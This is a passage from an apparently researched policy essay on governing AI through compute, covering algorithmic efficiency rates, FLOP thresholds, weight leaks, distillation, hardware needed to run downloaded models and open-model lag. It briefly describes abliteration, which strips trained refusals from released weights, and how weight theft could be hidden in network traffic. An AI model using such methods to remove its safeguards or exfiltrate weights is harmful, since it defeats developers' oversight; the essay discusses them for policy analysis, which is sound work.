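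The new cloud rule may be the best test so far. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If Chinese AI companies were relying on rented chips and the rule holds, releases should slow or prices rise over the following year. If neither happens, the companies have either found other chips or needed fewer than defenders of the restrictions think, and only customer records from before the deadline could show which explanation is right.

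## Why a fixed capability needs fewer chips each year

Even a chip control without leaks would become less effective at restricting any fixed capability, because reaching the same level takes fewer chips every year. Researchers have measured this effect longest in image recognition. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Language models have followed a similar course. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these cases to build a simple model of why costs fall and who benefits.

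### Money, operations and performance

Let $i$ be the money that a developer invests in training compute. Hardware price-performance, $f_h$, converts the money into operations. Algorithmic efficiency, $f_a$, converts the operations into performance $p$, which is something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts text:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both conversions improve over time. $f_h$ improves as chips get faster or cheaper, and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. $f_a$ improves when people find better model designs, training procedures or data. Together they make up "compute efficiency", the performance that a given sum of money buys.

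The function $f_c^t(i)$ gives the performance that a sum $i$ buys in year $t$. Since both conversions improve, $f_c^{t+1}(i) > f_c^t(i)$ for every $i$, so the same money buys a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. The sum that just buys a given level of performance this year will buy more than that level next year. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach the original level. This is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve up and to the left.

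### Three developers with different budgets

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with a large investor that develops the most advanced AI, a medium-sized company, and an individual or small research group. Some useful or dangerous ability, "Capability X", appears once an AI model passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford that level. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By that time, the large investor and the company have models far better than the one that first had Capability X.

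Recent scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, fit this picture. OpenAI's o1 led the index in December 2024 with 142.7 points. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a fairly small model with 35 billion weights, scored 145.0, while the best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6. The comparison is evidence that a small model can now reach an old frontier level, but much weaker evidence about who could train one, because Alibaba is a large company.

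The example assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can only use models they have trained themselves. All three assumptions are false, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Relaxing the first two helps large investors, but relaxing the third helps everyone else, because they can skip the training cost when a company publishes its weights.

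### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers agree fairly well on how fast hardware is improving, but they disagree widely about algorithms. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to 60.

The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a formula to models' errors in predicting text. In the formula, each weight and each piece of training data counts for more over time. The study covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate leaves out the later rounds of training,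 which have become important since. It also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient, which they aren't. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the study, acknowledges that this assumption could bias the rate substantially in either direction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about 6 times a year from benchmark scores. They place 179 models on a single scale of capability, $C$, and relate it to training compute, $F$:

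$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and $b$ is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, and the estimate for $k$ is 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year. The estimate for $k$ is uncertain because measuring it requires models of different sizes built in the same way, and the researchers had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated yearly reduction in compute is a factor of 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

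The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of benchmark levels, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is about 60. Results for single levels range from 2 to 30,000, which a commenter on the full version of the post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author, Aaron Scher, reran the numbers without two suspicious models and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. His overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The disagreement was smaller than it sounded, since the commenter also expected the minimum for one particular score to fall about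 thirteenfold over the following year, while warning that such scores overstate real progress.

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the estimates measure different things. The low estimate measures how quickly researchers improve the basic recipe, while MIRI's measures how quickly followers catch up. Followers have an easier job because they know the capability is possible, may know roughly how somebody achieved it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues try to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but MIRI deliberately includes them.

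The catch-up rate is the better guide for restriction, because the person a government wants to stop is nearly always a follower. However, part of that rate depends on having a stronger model to learn from. A developer without even paid access to one would probably catch up more slowly than MIRI's figures indicate.

The estimates also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a difficult benchmark level makes algorithms look more important, since an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it. Developers also train for popular benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Many leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use, so the estimates rely on the models that have usable figures.

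The gains from better algorithms may depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design used in today's language models, with the older LSTM and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. The usual estimate for large runs over the same decade is 22,000-fold.

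If this result holds, it offers a good deal of reassurance about people training models on phones, but much less about the eight chips in a basement. A single H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about 25 seconds at the realistic speed used earlier, and the eight chips could perform 10²³ in a year. At that scale, the paper's trend implies most of the 22,000-fold gain, or about 2.2 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate. This is a very long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations.

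Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a lower range of 2 to 6, from the 2024 study. It seems reasonable to plan with 3 as a slow case and 16 as a fast one, though a rate outside that range would not be surprising.

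Using a fixed capability also gets cheaper, though perhaps more slowly than training it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason at greater length. Demand for chips can therefore grow even as old capabilities get cheaper.

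### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears. How long does it take until somebody can train it for $100,000, roughly the price of four H100s? If algorithms cut the operations by a factor $a$ each year, and a dollar buys $h$ times as many operations each year, then the cost after $t$ years is

$$\text{cost}(t) = \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{(a h)^t}$$

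Hardware that doubles every two years has $h = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. For a thousandfold fall in cost, we need $(ah)^t = 1{,}000$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln a + \ln 1.41}$$

which gives 4.8 years if algorithms improve 3 times a year, 3.2 years at 6 times, and 2.2 years at 16 times.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million | Years until $100,000 |
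|---|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 times | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The estimated time is much less uncertain than the rates used to calculate it. The rates of 3 and 60 differ by a factor of 20, but the resulting times differ by a factor of less than four, because time depends on the logarithm of the rate. Even people who disagree about MIRI's number should agree that a training cost of $100 million protects a capability for years, not decades.

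The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, and that the rate for algorithms holds even at small budgets. It counts only the final training run, whereas real developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. It assumes that the data is available, which might not be true for a specialised scientific capability. Most of all, it assumes that the developer has the necessary skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, notes that keeping up with the frontier takes accumulated know-how that money alone does not buy. These omissions would mostly make the real times longer, though distillation or a published recipe would shorten them.

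The same arithmetic shows how long a chip control can delay a fixed capability. A buyer who pays double on the black market makes up the difference once the cost of the capability halves, which takes about six months if algorithms improve threefold a year and less than three months if they improve sixteenfold. A control that cuts someone's compute tenfold delays them by the times in the \$10 million column, which range from nineteen months at the threefold rate to nine months at the sixteenfold rate.

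A rival whose own compute is growing recovers faster still. If a restriction leaves a rival with $r$ times less compute, and the rival's compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, then

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln a + \ln g}$$

Chinese organisations have roughly a seventh of the American stock of AI compute, on the Epoch AI figures given earlier. If the compute behind their largest runs grows fivefold a year, they would reach a given capability about nine months late if the compute it requires falls 3 times a year, and about five months late if it falls 16 times. GPT-5 set the index's 150-point mark in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to pass it in Epoch AI's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, did so eight months later. That match is only weak support for the calculation, which treats each country as one developer and ignores rented chips and distillation. But the calculation does suggest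 that a large and lasting shortage of chips would produce a lag of only months, so a short lag is poor evidence that no shortage exists.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. A policy has a frontier target if it concerns the most capable models in existence, whatever they can do. For instance, a government may want to know how fast AI is advancing or to limit how many countries can compete at the top. A policy has a fixed-capability target if it aims to keep people from obtaining AI with one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid or engineer smallpox.

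Access effects eventually defeat a policy that restricts a fixed capability, but they hardly matter to one that restricts the frontier, because the frontier keeps advancing and remains expensive. Toner therefore thinks chip export controls are useless for preventing somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

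She explains the difference by imagining that nuclear technology had developed as AI has, so that a bomb took less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would later have to watch many more sites, and eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear weapons never became easier to make in this way, which is another reason to be careful with the precedent.

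Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to track chips, lock down weights and build safeguards into models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner accepts that each measure may be useful but objects to the idea that they could work indefinitely. She favours delaying the spread of a capability to prepare for it, though she admits that very fast progress could make the delay too short. She also notes that many people who argue for non-proliferation turn out, when pressed, to want only a delay of a year or two, so the two camps are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for that delay, which we can't determine from the model.

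### How a FLOP threshold ages

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Over time, such a threshold becomes too high for some purposes and too low for others.

Suppose a law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it is meant to cover one dangerous capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷. At first the law covers every developer who can produce that capability. If better algorithms cut the operations required by a factor of 3 each year, the requirement falls below 10²⁶ after 2.1 years. At a factor of 6 this takes 1.3 years, and at a factor of 16 it takes ten months. Cheaper chips don't change these times, because the law counts operations rather than dollars. After that, a developer can build a model with the dangerous capability without crossing the threshold.

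*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that the threshold must then come down. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce. Starting from 10²⁶, a threshold that falls by a factor of 3 each year reaches 10²³ after a little over six years, and one that falls by a factor of 16 gets there in two and a half. The eight chips in the basement could do that much computation in a year. To enforce a rule at that level, officials would have to find clusters that nobody monitors. In the paper's limiting case, one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute becomes infeasible.

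If the purpose is to oversee only the frontier, legislators would have to raise the threshold of 10²⁶ about fivefold each year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown at about that rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so after two years the leaders use about 25 times as much as before. A fixed threshold would still cover them, but it would also come to cover developers far behind them, whose models may no longer be remarkable.

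Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, two thresholds that both start at 10²⁶ would therefore be more than 200-fold apart after two years, with the frontier threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁷ and the fixed-capability threshold at about 1.1 × 10²⁵. One number cannot serve both purposes for long. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, a frontier rule gradually imposes paperwork on too many companies, which is a nuisance. The problem is more serious for a fixed-capability rule, which stops covering the capability it was written for without alerting regulators, because developers below the threshold have nothing to report.

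Counting operations can also understate the compute behind a distilled model. Epoch AI notes that estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the model's teacher. A law that counted the same way would class a distilled model as small even if its abilities came from an enormous training run. Regulators could count the teacher's compute too, but they would first have to know that there was a teacher.

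### Why new capabilities usually appear at the top

The performance effect, however, favours restriction. Improvements that let a small developer reach last year's frontier also help large developers move beyond it, and large developers increase their spending as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take single runs past a billion dollars by 2027. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.41-fold, a developer with a constant budget gets the equivalent of 4.2 times as much compute each year. A leader whose spending also grows 3.5-fold gets about 15 times as much.

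New general capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a handful of companies, in training runs large enough to notice. Officials can require those companies to test their models and report the results. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Rising costs also lengthen that time. A capability that first appears at $1 billion has one more factor of ten to fall before it costs $100,000, which adds 1.6 years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year and 0.7 years if they improve 16-fold. As long as frontier spending keeps growing, each new capability starts from a higher price than the last. If spending levelled off, the added time would stop growing.

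Several things can undermine the head start. Developers don't always notice what their models can do, and a dangerous ability may become known only after many people have access to the model. Specialised biology models similar to AlphaFold 2 may be dangerous without needing a large training run. Leaders can also reach a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders gained almost nothing by spending more, while everyone else caught up. A narrow offensive skill might have a similar ceiling, in which case a better model would do little to help the defender.

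Secrecy slows the access effect for everyone who has to train a model from scratch. Frontier companies publish far less about their methods than they did in 2019, so followers have to wait for leaks, for employees to change jobs, or for their own researchers to find the same tricks. People who can get the finished weights don't face this delay.

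## How a model is copied and what it takes to run the copy

Once an AI model's file is outside its developer's control, anybody can copy it at almost no cost. Ordinary hardware can run small models but not yet the largest ones, so opponents of restriction are only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that anybcan copy a model for free and run it on such hardware. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, for example, in July 2026. Anyone with a fast connection can download it in an afternoon, but very few people own a machine that can run it at a useful speed.

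### Four ways a model spreads

Most models spread because their developers publish them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July, and on 27 July it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), the company also released a technical report and three pieces of its training software, which help other developers build their own models.

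A publisher can attach licence conditions to the file. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the licence of the earlier Kimi K2, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Such a condition works on large companies but has little effect on criminals.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without the developer's involvement. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model. Z.ai could not have monitored or stopped the tests, even if the testers had been criminals.

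A model can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Within two weeks, hobbyists had compressed the smallest version enough to run it on a laptop. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies, but many remained. Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when a customer's employee leaked an old model. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer find out who leaked a file but can't undo the leak.

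The main difference between theft and a leak is that a thief has a reason to keep the copy private, because a government or rival company that steals a model gains most if nobody else has it. The thief's main practical obstacle is the size of the file. Moving 1.5 terabytes takes about 33 hours at 100 megabits a second, and that much outgoing traffic is conspicuous. At 10 megabits a second the transfer is easier to hide, but it takes about two weeks, which gives the developer more time to notice.

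Distillation trains a model on a large number of a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't require the stronger model's file. In March 2023, a group at Stanford used it on the smallest LLaMA model. They collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, answered in much the same style as the OpenAI model but was too small to hold as much knowledge. Distillation always gives a partial copy, because the new model learns what the questions covered. Its developer also needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on.

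In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Critics replied that American developers had also trained on other people's work without asking, and pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is irrelevant to how much the Chinese companies gained.

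The volumes suggest that distillation supplemented the companies' own work. Anthropic attributed roughly 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), DeepSeek got 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Volume alone isn't conclusive, though, because a small number of excellent examples can matter a good deal in the later rounds of training.

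Observers disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' success to credit to distillation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of several ways followers learn what a leader did. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the strength of Z.ai's later model simply to the company being very good at its job. Z.ai wasn't among the three companies that Anthropic named. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. This is plausible, since American services block many such requests, leaving fewer answers to train on. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the frontier on cyber tasks and about six months behind overall.

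### Why nobody can recall a published file

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Websites can recognise identical files by a digital fingerprint computed from their contents. However, changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model working as before.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights permanently removes all of these options. Makers of ordinary software can still fix faults after release by sending out updates, because users want the faults fixed, but somebody misusing a model has no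 reason to install a version that refuses more often.

Developers also build safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. A popular method called abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and changes the weights so that the model no longer produces it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals using only prompts, so it regards the results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

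All this makes the days before a release unusually important. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so Moonshot would have had time to reconsider the release if the testers had found something alarming.

A developer that publishes one model can still keep later versions closed, although people who have the published file can train it further or give it better tools.

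### From the number of weights to the number of chips

How easily people can copy and run a model depends on the size of its file. Engineers call the individual numbers in the file parameters, and

$$\text{file size in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, shrinks the file to a half or a quarter of its size and usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison notes, presumably because some parts use more than 4 bits.

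At 1 gigabit a second, a speed that many homes can get, 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to download, and the file fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte disk. QuantTrio, a group that publishes compressed models, complains in *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* that large files are expensive to host. But a disk and a three-hour download cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model.

Running the model is harder because the weights have to be in fast memory. The chips read the relevant weights for every token, so the model's speed depends on how quickly they can do this. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 H100s. In practice a buyer would need three eight-chip servers, which at the prices and power use given earlier would cost about $600,000 and draw 30 kilowatts. A company can easily afford this, but few individuals can.

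| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | Download at 1 gigabit a second | Minimum hardware to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 64 GB | 9 minutes | 1 chip of 80 GB |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 1 gaming card |
| 1.6 trillion parameters | 4 | 800 GB | 1.8 hours | 10 chips of 80 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5 | 875 GB | 1.9 hours | 11 chips of 80 GB |
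| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 18 chips of 80 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 70 chips of 80 GB |

Stronger compression reduces the number of servers needed. QuantTrio offers a version of K3 in which most parameters take 2.5 bits each, and says it runs on one server of eight H200s. This is plausible, because the weights take up roughly 875 gigabytes and eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. But rounding the parameters this much probably makes the model worse, so the version that fits on one server may not perform quite as well as the one that needs three.

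A patient user can get by with much less. K3's weights are divided into many blocks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose each token needs a fiftieth of the file, or 28 gigabytes, and a desktop computer reads this from a fast disk at 7 gigabytes a second. The computer would produce a token every four seconds and a 500-token answer in a little over half an hour. That is too slow for most purposes, but somebody who wants one dangerous answer might well wait.

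Small models are a different matter. One with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on a single gaming card. Epoch AI has worked out the limit more carefully for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 in August 2025 and has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) The card has to hold the weights, a cache in which the model keeps its notes on the text so far, and some supporting software:

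memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

In practice, 4-bit files average 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the 32-billion-parameter model's weights take up 16.1 gibibytes. The cache adds 6.6 gibibytes and overhead adds 2, for a total of 24.7 gibibytes, which fits in the card's memory. Epoch puts the limit for this card at about 40 billion parameters.

The result depends on the length of the text, because the cache grows with it. Epoch assumed 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer, for which Epoch estimates a cache of 15 gibibytes. The same model then needs about 33 gibibytes in total and no longer fits in memory unless its owner compresses the cache too. A small machine can therefore run short of memory on long tasks even when the weights fit comfortably.

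The best open-weight models are also getting larger, so people who can download them are increasingly unable to run them at home. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* compares K3's 2.8 trillion parameters with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model.

### How far open models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models available for download lag behind the best closed models in capability. Most researchers measure this lag by taking an open model, finding the first closed model that did equally well, and counting the months between the two releases. The measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used.

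GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Estimates of its lag range from about three and a half months to nearly seven. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI found it 4 months behind on short cyber tasks and just under 7 on a long simulated attack. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

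Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The newest figures, collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, show longer lags because they come from narrower tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026, and open models were about 7 months behind on a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

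| Measurement | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Combines many benchmarks, some of which developers may train for |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | One leading open model, one field |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months | A few benchmarks stand for each whole field |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months | The same |
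| AISI, cyber tasks, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months | No active defenders, and little effort to get the best out of open models |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | Patchy data, some of it not fully private |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4 to 6 months | Developers can train for the tests |
| Epoch AI, one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Old, and small models are often tuned for benchmarks |

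*How far behind are open models* (2026) gives the best explanation for much of the spread. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag is now 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

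The obvious reason for the difference is that some developers train on public questions or very similar tasks. CAISI's results fit this explanation. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) estimated eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, including some that nobody outside had seen. V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

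CAISI combines such scores with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$. The chance that the model solves the task is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

and CAISI picks the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it uses for reporting, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, which makes the odds about 14 times higher. So if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Eight months is evidently a large difference in ability.

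The private tests have problems too. Testers often rent open models from third parties to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is. *How far behind are open models* also warns that OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, which would exaggerate open models' lag. Even so, the private figures look closer to the truth for real work, where nobody has seen the questions in advance. Epoch's average lag of four months also looks a little low by its own index. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch compares with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took about eight months to get from one to the other.

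There is less agreement about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured on cyber tasks for most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and claim that open models match the first leading closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. The drop in their numbers is smaller, from 8.5 months for the models that introduced long reasoning to 4.8 or 6 months for the current agents, depending on the pair of models. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. The two findings are compatible, because open models can match the first closed model of an era sooner while the newest closed models move further ahead.

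These figures all measure lags that have already closed, so we can't tell from them when today's best closed models will have an open equivalent. UK AISI makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. Three months later, Kimi K3 was well short of the leaders. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never made the software run code of its choosing. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

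Lags measured from release dates also leave out the time that closed models spend inside their companies before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that after training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. Developers and any officials they inform can therefore have months more warning than the published lags imply.

The most careful estimate for a gaming card is still Epoch AI's from August 2025. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best closed models and another to the best open models small enough for the card, then measured how many months apart they were. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures and 12 on the fourth, which reflects users' preferences. The index scores given earlier allow a rough update. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is small enough for an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Its 145.0 points in April 2026 put it between o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025, so it was between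 8 and 16 months behind, not counting any loss from compression.

### A few answers or thousands of agents

Once a model can be downloaded, the protection that scarce chips still give depends on how much computing a harm requires. Limits on chips can do almost nothing about harms that need only a few good answers. A person who wants help with a dangerous biological procedure may need a few thousand words, which a gaming card can produce in minutes if a small model is capable enough. If the task needs a large model, the slow desktop computer described above could produce them in hours. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

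Finding a way into a computer system takes more work but is still cheap. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. One working attack can be used on many computers, so the damage isn't limited by the computing used to develop the attack.

Longer attacks use more computing. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which at advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Somebody with enough chips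 can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by running it more times. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and failed attempts set off no alarms.

An agent is a program in which a model works on a task by itself for many steps. Say each agent uses 100 million tokens a day. On the rough assumption that a server of eight chips processes 20,000 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, one server can run about 17 agents. A thousand agents would then need 58 servers, or about 460 chips, drawing 580 kilowatts. Ten thousand would need about 4,600 chips and nearly 6 megawatts. These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, but an operation of this size needs a data centre, with the suppliers and power contracts that make large clusters visible.

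Renting avoids the purchase, and at DeepSeek's advertised price a thousand runs a day would cost only about $1,200. The barrier to renting is that the provider can see a thousand agents carrying out attacks and cut them off. Chip scarcity therefore restrains criminals and small groups who want to work on a large scale unobserved. It hardly restrains a state, since 4,600 chips are less than 1% of Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

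Defenders can run the copies too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems in 2026. Most defenders also have more legitimate access to chips than most attackers.

Even this limit weakens over time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold gain from algorithms each year. At that rate, the thousand agents that need 460 chips now will need about 150 in a year and about 50 in two.

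## Laws that restrict model weights and access to models

A government that wants to keep a model from spreading has to act while somebody still controls the file. The closest precedent is encryption software, which is as easy to copy as a model. For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to keep such software from leaving the country.

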